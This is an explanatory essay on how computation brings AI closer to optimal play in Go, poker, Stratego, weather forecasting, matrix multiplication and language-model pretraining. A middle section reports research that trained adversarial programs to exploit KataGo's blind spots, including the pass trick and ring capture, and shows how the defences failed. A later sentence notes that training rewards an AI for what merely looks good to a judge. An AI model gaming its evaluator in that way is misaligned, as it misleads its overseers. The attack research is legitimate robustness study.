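In 2009, van der Werf and Winands expected someone to solve 6×6 within five years, but it was still unsolved as of October 2026. Kharma and Schintke's measurements show that every two or three extra points multiply the work by about ten, so the six points between 5×6 and 6×6 multiply it by 100 to 1,000. They estimate that 6×6 would take their machine at least 50 days. At the upper end of that range, it would take about two years. A 7×7 board has 13 more points than 6×6. Starting from 50 days and using the lower growth rate, it would take the same machine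 about 2,900 years. Many machines could share the work, but the full 19×19 board is far beyond this method.

For boards from 6×6 to 9×9, the best evidence comes from opening books that volunteers computed with KataGo. A book is a tree of positions, each with an evaluation. To extend it, KataGo searches a position for the best move, then searches again with that move forbidden to examine alternatives it would normally neglect. For the 7×7 book, the first search usually examined about 15,000 positions.

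While the 7×7 book grew fiftyfold, the evaluation of its main lines hardly changed in the first five to seven moves. Its makers suspect most of these lines are optimal, and that a program combining the book with a strong search might be close to unbeatable. They also expect the book to contain mistakes and don't call the game solved. On 8×8, the evaluation of important lines changed several times during the work. On 9×9, an expansion of the book in February 2026 still changed the expected result of various lines as early as several moves into the game.

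Human analysis supports some of these values. Li (2023), a talk by the Chinese professional Li Zhe, gives the same 4 points for 6×6 and adds that there are too many optimal lines to count easily. For 7×7, *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015) announced Li's earlier solution, in which Black wins by 9 points under Japanese rules. Van der Werf replied that this agreed with human solutions going back to 1989 and asked what was new. In 2020, however, players using KataGo found a strong move for White that all the earlier analyses had apparently missed. According to the KataGo (2021) notes on 7×7, the margin is probably 8 under Japanese rules but still appears to be 9 under Chinese rules. Human analysts had therefore probably agreed on a wrong result for decades, as they had for two bishops against a knight in chess.

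### Handicap stones as a scale

On the full board, handicap stones can be converted into points. Black's first move is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation, called komi. Korea uses a komi of 6.5 points, which roughly balances the game.

A two-stone handicap game starts from the same position as a game in which Black moves, White passes and Black moves again. The pass shifts the balance by twice the komi, or about 13 points, because it transfers the advantage of the next move from White to Black. If White receives no komi, Black leads by 19.5 points, with 6.5 from moving first and 13 from the pass. Each further stone adds roughly another 13.

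Press estimates for the two-stone games below are close to this figure. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the advantage at about 17 points. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives Black an 18.5-point advantage and a 99% chance of winning.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin had Black and two handicap stones in each game.

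| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won when Shin resigned at move 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and, as 羊城晚报 reports, could not compute while Shin was thinking. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. That article is an automatically written brief, so the hardware detail is less certain than the results.

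The second game lasted nearly five hours. Shin chose an opening that quickly settled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. At one point in the middle of the game, Shin expected to lose. In the third game, Shin avoided complicated fighting, built up a large area from move 80 onward, and was never in serious trouble.

Hardly anyone had expected Shin to win. The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited by 观察者网, describes KataGo's earlier results against professionals who received two stones as overwhelming, but gives no figures. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game even with that handicap.

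Some later coverage left out the handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention it in the headline or the opening, which says that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo. This makes the match look like a reversal of AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol in 2016, which was played in even games. Shin's wins instead show that the best human can sometimes hold on to a lead of 17 to 20 points against this program.

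The difference between Shin and KataGo under these conditions is therefore around two stones, but three games can't determine it precisely. A player who won only 14% of such games would win at least two out of three about one time in twenty, and one who won 98% would lose at least one out of three about as often. KataGo would presumably be stronger with more than 20 seconds per move or with faster hardware.

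If Shin started 18.5 points ahead and won the second game by 4.5, Shin's mistakes lost roughly 14 points more than KataGo's. In the third game, the difference was about 7 points. Part of this loss was probably deliberate, since a player who is ahead often gives up a few points to simplify the position.

These are differences between two players' mistakes, so they don't show how large the mistakes were. In the second game, Shin could have lost 20 points through mistakes and KataGo 6, or Shin 60 and KataGo 46, and the result would have been the same. We couldn't distinguish these cases however many games they played against each other.

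A match against a perfect player would not settle the matter either. If Black's two stones are enough to win, White is lost from the start, so a perfect player could choose any move. A perfect player that maximized its score would lose by at most about 18 points, but to win, White must set problems that a human is likely to get wrong. KataGo might do this better than some perfect players.

### Opponents trained to find a weakness

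KataGo's results against professionals show its strength against opponents who are trying to play good Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested it against opponents trained only to beat KataGo.

The researchers trained the attacking program with a variant of AlphaZero's method. It played against a fixed version of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the attacker first played against an early, weak version. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers replaced its opponent with a later version or let the opponent search more. The attacker could feed positions into KataGo's network but had no access to the network's weights.

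The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It exploited the scoring rules for computer Go, which count all stones left on the board as alive. The attacker secured one corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's territory. A human would consider those stones dead, but KataGo could not count the empty points around them until it removed them. KataGo passed too early, the attacker also passed, and the game ended with the attacker ahead.

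The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when this could still change the result, and trained a new attacker, which exploited a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and gradually surrounds it. KataGo does not detect the danger until the attacker can capture the whole ring, which usually decides the game. Training this attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

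| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions. The attacker searched only about 600. Going from 4,096 to 10 million positions takes a little over eleven doublings, and each doubling gained KataGo about 33 Elo points against this opponent. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the first two rows include the restriction on passing, but that restriction hardly changed KataGo's overall strength. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million positions. A likely reason is that its search relies on a network that misjudges the ring, just as Leela's search relied on its network's misjudgements in some of its endgame errors.

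These figures also give a minimum for KataGo's exploitability, which is its average loss per game to the opponent that counters it best. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo loses at least 0.44 points per game to that opponent, even at the largest search budget. The true figure may be higher, because a better attacker may exist. Wang and colleagues note that Timbers and colleagues (2022) attacked a copy of AlphaZero in a similar way, winning 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move.

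The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle. This one occurs at a superhuman level, although some researchers had argued that cycles become less important as players of games like Go get stronger.

Human experts learned the method from the attacker's games and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer. So Shin was not the first person to beat a program of this strength.

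### Defences

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust? (2024)* tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first was to train KataGo on positions constructed to contain the ring attack. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which looks for local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. If the old type of network had caused the blind spot, the new one might not have it.

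Some of the defences worked against existing attackers, but none withstood newly trained ones. In one case, the researchers adapted an old attacker to the defended program using only 8% as much computation as the defence had, and the attacker won with a slight variation of its original strategy. The defended program had apparently learned to recognise particular examples of the attack but not the general principle.

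Go should be a favourable case for such defences. Its rules are fixed, the programs are far stronger than humans, and good play against ordinary opponents does not conflict with good play against attackers, since a perfect player would be safe from both.

### Strong on average, weak in unusual positions

A program can therefore be stronger than every human on average and still make enormous errors in some positions. In chess endgames, Leela's raw policy also did worst in rare kinds of positions. A small search removed most of Leela's errors, but KataGo still made its errors with a search of millions of positions.

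One can reply that large rings of this kind seldom arise in ordinary play, because players don't normally build them and a strong opponent has better moves than slowly surrounding one. KataGo's training games probably contained few examples for the same reason. If the blind spot affected ordinary games, professionals would probably not have found KataGo so hard to beat with two handicap stones. The weakness may have almost no practical effect for someone who uses the program to analyse normal games.

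This is a good defence of KataGo's rating, but not of the idea that it plays almost perfectly. KataGo gained its rating against opponents who did not look for the weakness, and an opponent who knows about it can aim for it in every game.

Blind spots also occur in less bizarre positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* identifies unusual shapes as a general weakness of modern Go programs, and describes training in which KataGo began its games from selected positions to gain experience with them. In the 9×9 books, forced searches of neglected moves keep correcting KataGo's judgement of recognisable openings, even though the searches examine up to 500,000 positions at a time. These errors are usually much smaller than the loss of a large ring, but one point can change the result of a closely balanced game.

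## Returns to computation under hidden information and outside games

Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, and fixed rules decide who has won. Most other tasks differ in at least one of these ways. The best possible performance may then be harder to reach, and sometimes it is unclear what "best possible" means.

Chance alone barely complicates the definition of optimal play. Kaneko and Yamashita calculated that perfect play in 2048 on the 4×3 board earns 50,724.26 points on average from the most common starting positions. The optimum is known exactly, but finding it takes more work than it would without chance, because alpha-beta pruning doesn't help when a position's value is an average over the possible next events.

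### Why perfect players bluff

Hidden information changes what optimal play is. In a small poker game, the pot holds one chip, and player A has either a winning or a losing hand with equal probability. Only A knows which. A may bet one chip, and B must then either call by adding a chip or fold and give up the pot. If A doesn't bet, the better hand takes the pot. The table shows A's average winnings per hand.

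| Hands on which A bets | If B always folds | If B always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Winning hands only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All winning hands and half the losing ones | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All hands | 1.00 | 0.50 |

B can hold A to 0.50 by folding to every bet if A never bluffs, or by calling every bet if A always bluffs. Bluffing with half the losing hands guarantees A 0.75, and B can hold A to 0.75 by calling half the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and 0.75 is the value of the game.

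A losing hand therefore has no single correct move in this game. A should bet with it some fraction of the time, and the right fraction depends on what A does with winning hands. For the same reason, a program can't work backward through poker one position at a time, as it can in a chess endgame. The value of a bet depends on which hands the opponent thinks the player might hold, and that depends on what the player would have done with other cards.

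### Limit poker

Bowling and colleagues computed a near-perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size and number of bets. The game has 3.2 × 10¹⁷ states, more than Connect Four but fewer than checkers. Players can't tell many of these states apart, so they face fewer distinct decision points, about 1.4 × 10¹³ after merging equivalent hands.

The poker program Cepheus learned by playing against itself and recording its regret for every possible action in every situation. Regret is how much more the program would have won by always choosing that action. Suppose that in some situation calling has a total regret of 3, folding 1 and raising −2. The program then calls three quarters of the time, folds one quarter and never raises. It also resets the regret for raising to zero, so that it can start raising again as soon as raising proves profitable. As the rounds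 continue, the two sides' strategies approach an equilibrium.

The Cepheus computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. It went through the whole game 1,579 times and used 900 core-years. Othello took about 1,300, which is not much more given that it has vastly more positions. The difference in computation was small because the Othello proof had to cover only a tiny fraction of those positions, while Cepheus needed a strategy for every situation in its game.

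The result is not exactly optimal. Its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Bowling and colleagues count the game as "essentially" solved because nobody could detect such a small weakness by playing. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. Luck changes the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation), so the average result over a lifetime is uncertain by

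$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand.}$$

The factor 1.64 corresponds to 95% confidence, so even the best possible opponent, playing for a lifetime, would have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind Cepheus. Under perfect play, the player who deals is known to win between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand on average.

This measure let Bowling and colleagues evaluate older programs. The first column shows each program's loss to the best counter-strategy against it, and the second shows its loss to Cepheus, both in big blinds per thousand hands.

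| Program | Loss to the best counter-strategy | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 1 | 0 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 big blinds per thousand hands. The 2009 program lost more than half that much against the opponent that countered it best, yet it lost only 19 per thousand to Cepheus and did better there than its predecessor. Leading programs also beat each other by tiny margins. Someone who saw only these matches would have concluded that play was steadily approaching perfection and that the 2009 program was another step forward. Similarly, in Go, KataGo's rating did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack. In limit poker, however, the worst case can be calculated, so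 nobody has to train attackers to find it.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece reveals its rank only in battle. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. The most successful poker programs reason explicitly about all the hands a player could hold, but Stratego has far too many arrangements for that.

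*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that uses one network to choose moves and another to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. Before each move, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out candidate moves against them, and raises the probabilities of the moves that do well. It then picks a move at random according to these probabilities, because predictable play would reveal its own hidden pieces.

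In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks and knew that the program would not adapt, so he could look for weaknesses and try them again. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against participants.

Training cost a few thousand dollars. It took 16 H100 graphics processors one week, and the network that guesses hidden pieces took four of them another four days. An earlier industrial project had spent about 500 times as much on computation and generated 30 times as many training games without reaching the level of the best humans. Most of the difference therefore came from better methods. One method made large changes to the strategy early in training and small ones later, while gradually relaxing a rule that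 keeps the strategy random. When the researchers relaxed the rule too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

Stratego has an equilibrium because it is a finite two-player zero-sum game, but the equilibrium strategy is unknown, and the match doesn't show how far Ataraxos is from it. Twenty games against an adapting human are a tougher test than twenty against a fixed program, but a far weaker one than the trained attackers that KataGo faced. The older poker programs show how large an undetected weakness can be.

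An equilibrium strategy's guarantee also requires exactly two opposing sides. The same methods produced the best program so far for Hanabi, a card game in which teammates see each other's cards but not their own. The players share one score, so optimal play is whatever gives the team the highest average. The maximum score is 25, but some deals may make that impossible, and the best achievable average is unknown. With three or more competing players, even the definition of optimal play becomes doubtful. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose heavily, because there may be several equilibria and the other players may have chosen a different one.

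### Weather, proteins and oil

Physical tasks have no opponent, and performance on them has natural units. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess and Go with three such tasks. They collected historical records of computing power and performance in each field, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

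| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Data points | Share of variation the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

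In every field, multiplying computing power by a given factor went with a fixed gain in performance. In chess, the gain was 73 points per doubling, in line with direct tests in which a program gets more time.

That agreement is partly luck. A direct test changes only the computing power, but the chess data cover 1957 to 2019, when programs also became cleverer. The slope of a line fitted to those data therefore includes some of the improvement that came from better software. Thompson and colleagues attribute only 12% of the variation in chess to everything except computing power, which is hard to reconcile with Hippke's estimate of the contribution from better algorithms since Deep Blue. They defend the causal reading by pointing out that engineers test it directly. The American weather service, for example, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours to see whether the forecast improves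 before it buys a faster machine. This shows that more computing power helps, but it doesn't establish that the slope of the historical line measures how much.

There is also less evidence for some fields than for others. The protein result is based on five programs, because hardly any of about 200 publications reported how much computation they used. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but dropped three for lack of reliable data.

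None of the three physical lines can stay straight indefinitely. The best protein program in the data scored 92, so at 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computation, it would reach the maximum of 100 with about 16 times as much. The average three-day temperature error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. At the fitted rate, nine more tenfold increases in computation would eliminate the error, but no meteorologist expects that to happen. In Hex, Jones could follow the line until it flattened at perfect play, whereas the physical data stop well before their lines flatten.

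The oil figures resemble Hex on a growing board. Companies drill the easy sites first, and with constant computing power BP's success rate would have dropped by 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which on the fitted line was worth 10 points, so even exponential growth in computation would not have kept the success rate steady. These numbers are rough because two steady trends over the same years are hard to separate, and one company's wells are a small sample. But they illustrate how performance can stagnate or decline while computation contributes a great deal.

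### The limit that chaos sets on weather forecasts

The weather has a limit that comes from physics. A forecast starts from measurements that are never exact, and small errors grow. If an initial error $e$ doubles every $\tau$ days, it reaches the largest tolerable error $E$ after

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

days. With a doubling time of a day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate extend the useful forecast by five days. This is one reason to expect constant gains from exponentially growing effort, and it matches a 2019 estimate by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, who found that a tenfold reduction in initial errors would add up to five days.

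By this formula alone, forecasts could reach as far ahead as anyone cared to pay for. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered chaos in simple weather equations, argued in 1969 that they can't. Small whirls change faster than large ones, so errors in them double faster. In the standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of the smallest whirl a forecaster can observe buys only about 0.63 times as much extra time as the previous halving did. If the first halving buys one day, all of them together buy

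$$1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots \approx 2.7 \text{ days.}$$

Even infinitely fine measurements would therefore extend the forecast by only a finite amount. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The optimum here is an estimate based on theory and simulation, since nobody has a perfect forecast to compare with.

Machine learning has since changed the relation between computing power and accuracy that Thompson and colleagues found in data up to 2017. In 2024 Google DeepMind published GenCast, a neural network trained on four decades of past weather. It was more accurate than the leading European ensemble forecast on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single specialised processor, while the traditional forecast needs a supercomputer. This comparison slightly understates the computation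 behind GenCast, because its training records are the output of a physical model running on supercomputers. Still, forecasts became more accurate while needing far less computation, so the earlier relation was specific to one method of forecasting the weather.

The two-week limit has also come into question. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier network from the same laboratory, until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts retained some skill for more than 30 days. Nobody can make these adjustments in advance, since they depend on the later weather. They may also correct faults in the network as well as errors in the measurements, and the same starting conditions improved a different network's forecasts much less. A network may also underestimate how fast tiny errors grow. The experiment therefore weakens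 confidence in the two-week figure but does not establish a better one.

### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication has rules as exact as those of chess, but the problem has no size limit. An $n \times n$ matrix is a square table of numbers, and the schoolbook method of multiplying two of them takes about $n^3$ steps. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, traces the search for a faster method to 1969, when the German mathematician Volker Strassen multiplied two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the same method can be used to multiply them in turn. Doubling $n$ then multiplies the work by seven, and the number of steps grows as $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.81}$.

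Later methods lowered the exponent to just above 2.37. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries and a program must write them all down. Many experts expected the true value to be 2.

A computer-checked proof from OpenAI puts the exponent of matrix multiplication at 9/4. In early October 2026, the company published a method, found by an internal AI model, that achieves this exponent. Shpilka (2026) wrote it up independently within the month in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A proof that no method can do better followed on 24 November. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that if such a proof holds, the old conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing down their entries is false. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language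 that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt that version from scratch, and two separate checking programs accepted it.

By this proof, the optimum is exactly 9/4, and the method that OpenAI's model found in October already reaches it. Until then, the best exponent seemed to be 0.37 above the ideal, but only 0.12 of that gap could be closed. The other 0.25 came from assuming an optimum that was impossible to reach, and any estimate of how far the field had come would have been wrong by the same amount. Experts on chess endgames had sometimes made the opposite mistake, believing that a position was a draw when it was a win.

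A proof settled this, as in Nim. Exhaustive computation could not have, because no table can list infinitely many methods and matrix sizes. The exponent stayed near 2.37 for years and then dropped to its final value in one step, unlike the smooth curves for Hex and chess.

The change may matter little in practice. If both methods had the same overhead, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would make multiplying two matrices with a million rows each about five times as fast. But exponents leave out overhead, so a method with a lower exponent can be slower at every size that fits in a computer.

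### Forecasting world events

Forecasters estimate the probability of events such as a law passing this year or two countries signing a treaty. The Brier score measures how good these forecasts are by averaging the squared difference between forecast and outcome over many questions, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

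If an event has a true probability $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Only the second term, the forecaster's error, can fall to zero. For an event with a probability of 30%, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 40% averages 0.22. A score of 0.22 could thus come from nearly perfect forecasts of unpredictable events or from poor forecasts of predictable ones.

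Nobody knows $p$ for a political event that happens only once, and its value depends on what the forecaster knows. A person who had read tomorrow's newspaper would give every event in it a probability of 0 or 1, and someone with better sources today can forecast better than someone with only public ones. The best possible score is therefore undefined until we specify what the forecaster is allowed to know, and even then it is unknown.

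Researchers compare forecasters with each other instead. On ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people chosen for their outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.081 in October 2025, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. The best language model listed at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute used a straight-line projection to estimate that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since that comparison, so it is a poor guide to who is ahead now.

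Matching the best humans would be a milestone like Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, but it would not show how much further programs could improve. Chess programs went on to become much stronger than the best humans.

### Predicting text

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to what actually came next. If the model gives the right continuation a probability of 50%, its loss on that prediction is 0.69, which falls to 0.11 at 90%. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss.

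Like the Brier score, the loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = H + D.$$

$H$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, since a sentence can often continue in several ways. $D$ is the extra loss from the model's wrong probabilities. A perfect model would have $D = 0$ and a loss of $H$, so an optimum exists for any given source of text. Its value is unknown, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap to perfection an improvement closes. For example, a drop in loss from 0.60 to 0.50 closes half the gap if $H$ is 0.40, but only a fifth if $H$ is 0.10.

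In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted AI developers to adopt loss as a common measure so that they could agree on when to slow down. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

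This is the opposite of what one would expect near a limit. In the usual formula for such curves, each tenfold increase in computation reduces $D$ by the same percentage, so successive increases lower the loss by less and less. A faster decline needs computation that grows faster than before, better methods, better data, or a change in what is being measured. But a faster decline doesn't show that the limit is far away, because a program's improvement can speed up at any distance from it.

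The curve also plots loss against each model's release date, not the computation used to build it, so it can't give a return on computation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then benefited all at once from the research of those years and from computing power it had not yet been able to use. On this account, the curve is steep because a backlog is clearing, and it should flatten again. A few more models would help to distinguish a backlog from a lasting change of pace.

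Measurement may also play a part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which affects the score, and that the code sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts this himself.

Better data and model designs lower the loss, as does cheaper computation. AlphaZero made its own training data by playing, but a language model depends at first on text that people have written and collected. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of one year's methods and one year's text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more computation, and better model designs had the effect of 3.7 times more.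 They used little computation by current standards and judged the models by fairly easy tests, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

Loss also doesn't capture everything a finished model can do. By Mowshowitz's reading of the same data, loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's models improved greatly. The improvement came from later stages of training, in which models practise solving problems and learn to reason at length before they answer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of basing limits on loss, and publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic, which he co-founded. Loss has since departed from its earlier trend while two general indexes of capability have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och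 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which loss misses because it measures single predictions.

Tests with right and wrong answers have a known maximum score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the logarithm of a model's accuracy on several common tests follows a simple power law in the computation used for training. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies that logarithm by the same fraction. If that fraction were one half, accuracy would rise from 25% to 50%, then to 71%, 84% and 92%. The curve approaches its ceiling as the win rates of game programs do, but this ceiling is only the maximum score on the test. Even if a model answers every question correctly, we still don't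 know how far it is from the best possible performance on the tasks the test was meant to represent.

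## Arguments from games to AI in open environments

In Connect Four and on small Hex boards, cheaper computation brought programs so close to perfect play that matches against a perfect opponent hardly showed a difference. Writers on the future of AI draw opposite conclusions from results in games. Some expect AI systems to level off near human ability at many real tasks, while others expect them to surpass people by as much as chess programs have. Most real tasks take place in open environments, which have no complete, fixed list of states, moves and goals, so conclusions from games may not apply to them.

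### What games provide

Five features of games made it easier for computation to close the gap.

Steady growth in computation eventually produces perfect play on a Hex board that, like a chessboard, stays the same size. But if the Hex board grows fast enough, a program falls further and further behind perfect play.

Programmers also know a game's rules exactly. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that knowing the rules lets a program plan ahead, so the only technical problem with Go was its scale. Without the rules, a program has to learn from experience how its environment works, and it may choose a plan that looks good only because of a mistake in what it learned. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Atari video games without being given the rules, but it could easily get a lot of practice.

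The third feature is easy practice, because a computer can simulate a game exactly and with very few resources. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), note that a program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in the real world. Suppose a learner gets a reward only after completing a series of actions, and each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. About 35% of attempts get through ten actions, but only one in 38,000 gets through a hundred. AlphaZero played that many games of chess every half minute during training, whereas no company can try that many strategies.

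The goal of a game is fixed, but people disagree about what they want or change their minds, and no behaviour is optimal until they settle on a goal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that even for a single piece of software, working out exactly what the customer wants is a surprisingly large part of the job.

Finally, anyone can check who won a game. Engineers can test a bridge design before construction, but Barak and Edelman argue that nobody can assess a company's long-term strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Without a reliable check, training rewards an AI for whatever looks good to the judge.

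Other tasks share some of these features.

| | Chess | Proving a theorem | Compressing video | Running a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | yes | no | roughly | no |
| Known rules | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cheap, exact simulator | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed goal | yes | yes | yes, once engineers choose a measure | open to dispute |
| Checkable result | yes | yes, with a formal proof | yes | years later, if ever |

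Mathematics has no fixed size, yet an AI model found a method of matrix multiplication with the best possible exponent. A program can therefore reach the optimum in a task that lacks one of the features.

Dean lists DeepMind's gains from applying its game-playing methods to other problems. MuZero's approach improved video compression at YouTube and memory allocation on chips by about 4% each. More specialised versions brought gains of 5% to 30% in tasks such as chip layout and sorting. These percentages, which look small beside the margins in Go, don't show how far the programs are from the optimum. If the best possible video encoder would save 5%, for example, a program that saves 4% has closed most of the gap.

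### A world larger than any agent

In 2024 the AI researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis", that the world is always bigger than the agent acting in it, so the agent never has enough memory and computation to represent everything that could matter to its decisions. Faster computers don't necessarily help, because other agents have them too, which makes the world more complicated.

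Researchers usually model an environment that exceeds the agent's capacity by limiting the agent, for example by capping how much information it can store. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead puts the agent inside an unbounded environment that can simulate an agent of any finite size. Because the agent is part of this environment, the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent becomes.

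The best strategy for such an agent keeps changing. For example, a courier who can remember only 1,000 of a city's million streets does best by forgetting the streets of one district after moving to another and learning the new ones. A complete chess table, by contrast, never needs to change. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two requirements for a simulated big world: added capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning.

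These are requirements for a simulator, and nobody has shown that the real world meets them. The difference in size between a part and the whole may not matter for a given task. A thermostat, for example, is far smaller than the world and still keeps a room warm.

### Far from optimal and still ahead

Many theories of advanced AI describe an ideal agent, which always chooses the action with the best expected result for its goal. The big world hypothesis suggests an objection:

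1. In a large environment, finding the best action takes more computation than any agent will have.
2. An agent that can't find the best action will often act differently from an ideal one.
3. Theories of ideal agents therefore describe real AI systems badly.

Go supports this objection. KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet it loses to an attack that no perfect player would fall for. Still, whether the theory describes KataGo badly depends on what one wants to predict. If we assume that KataGo plays perfectly, we will correctly predict that it beats any amateur in an ordinary game, but we will be wrong about an amateur who has learned the attack.

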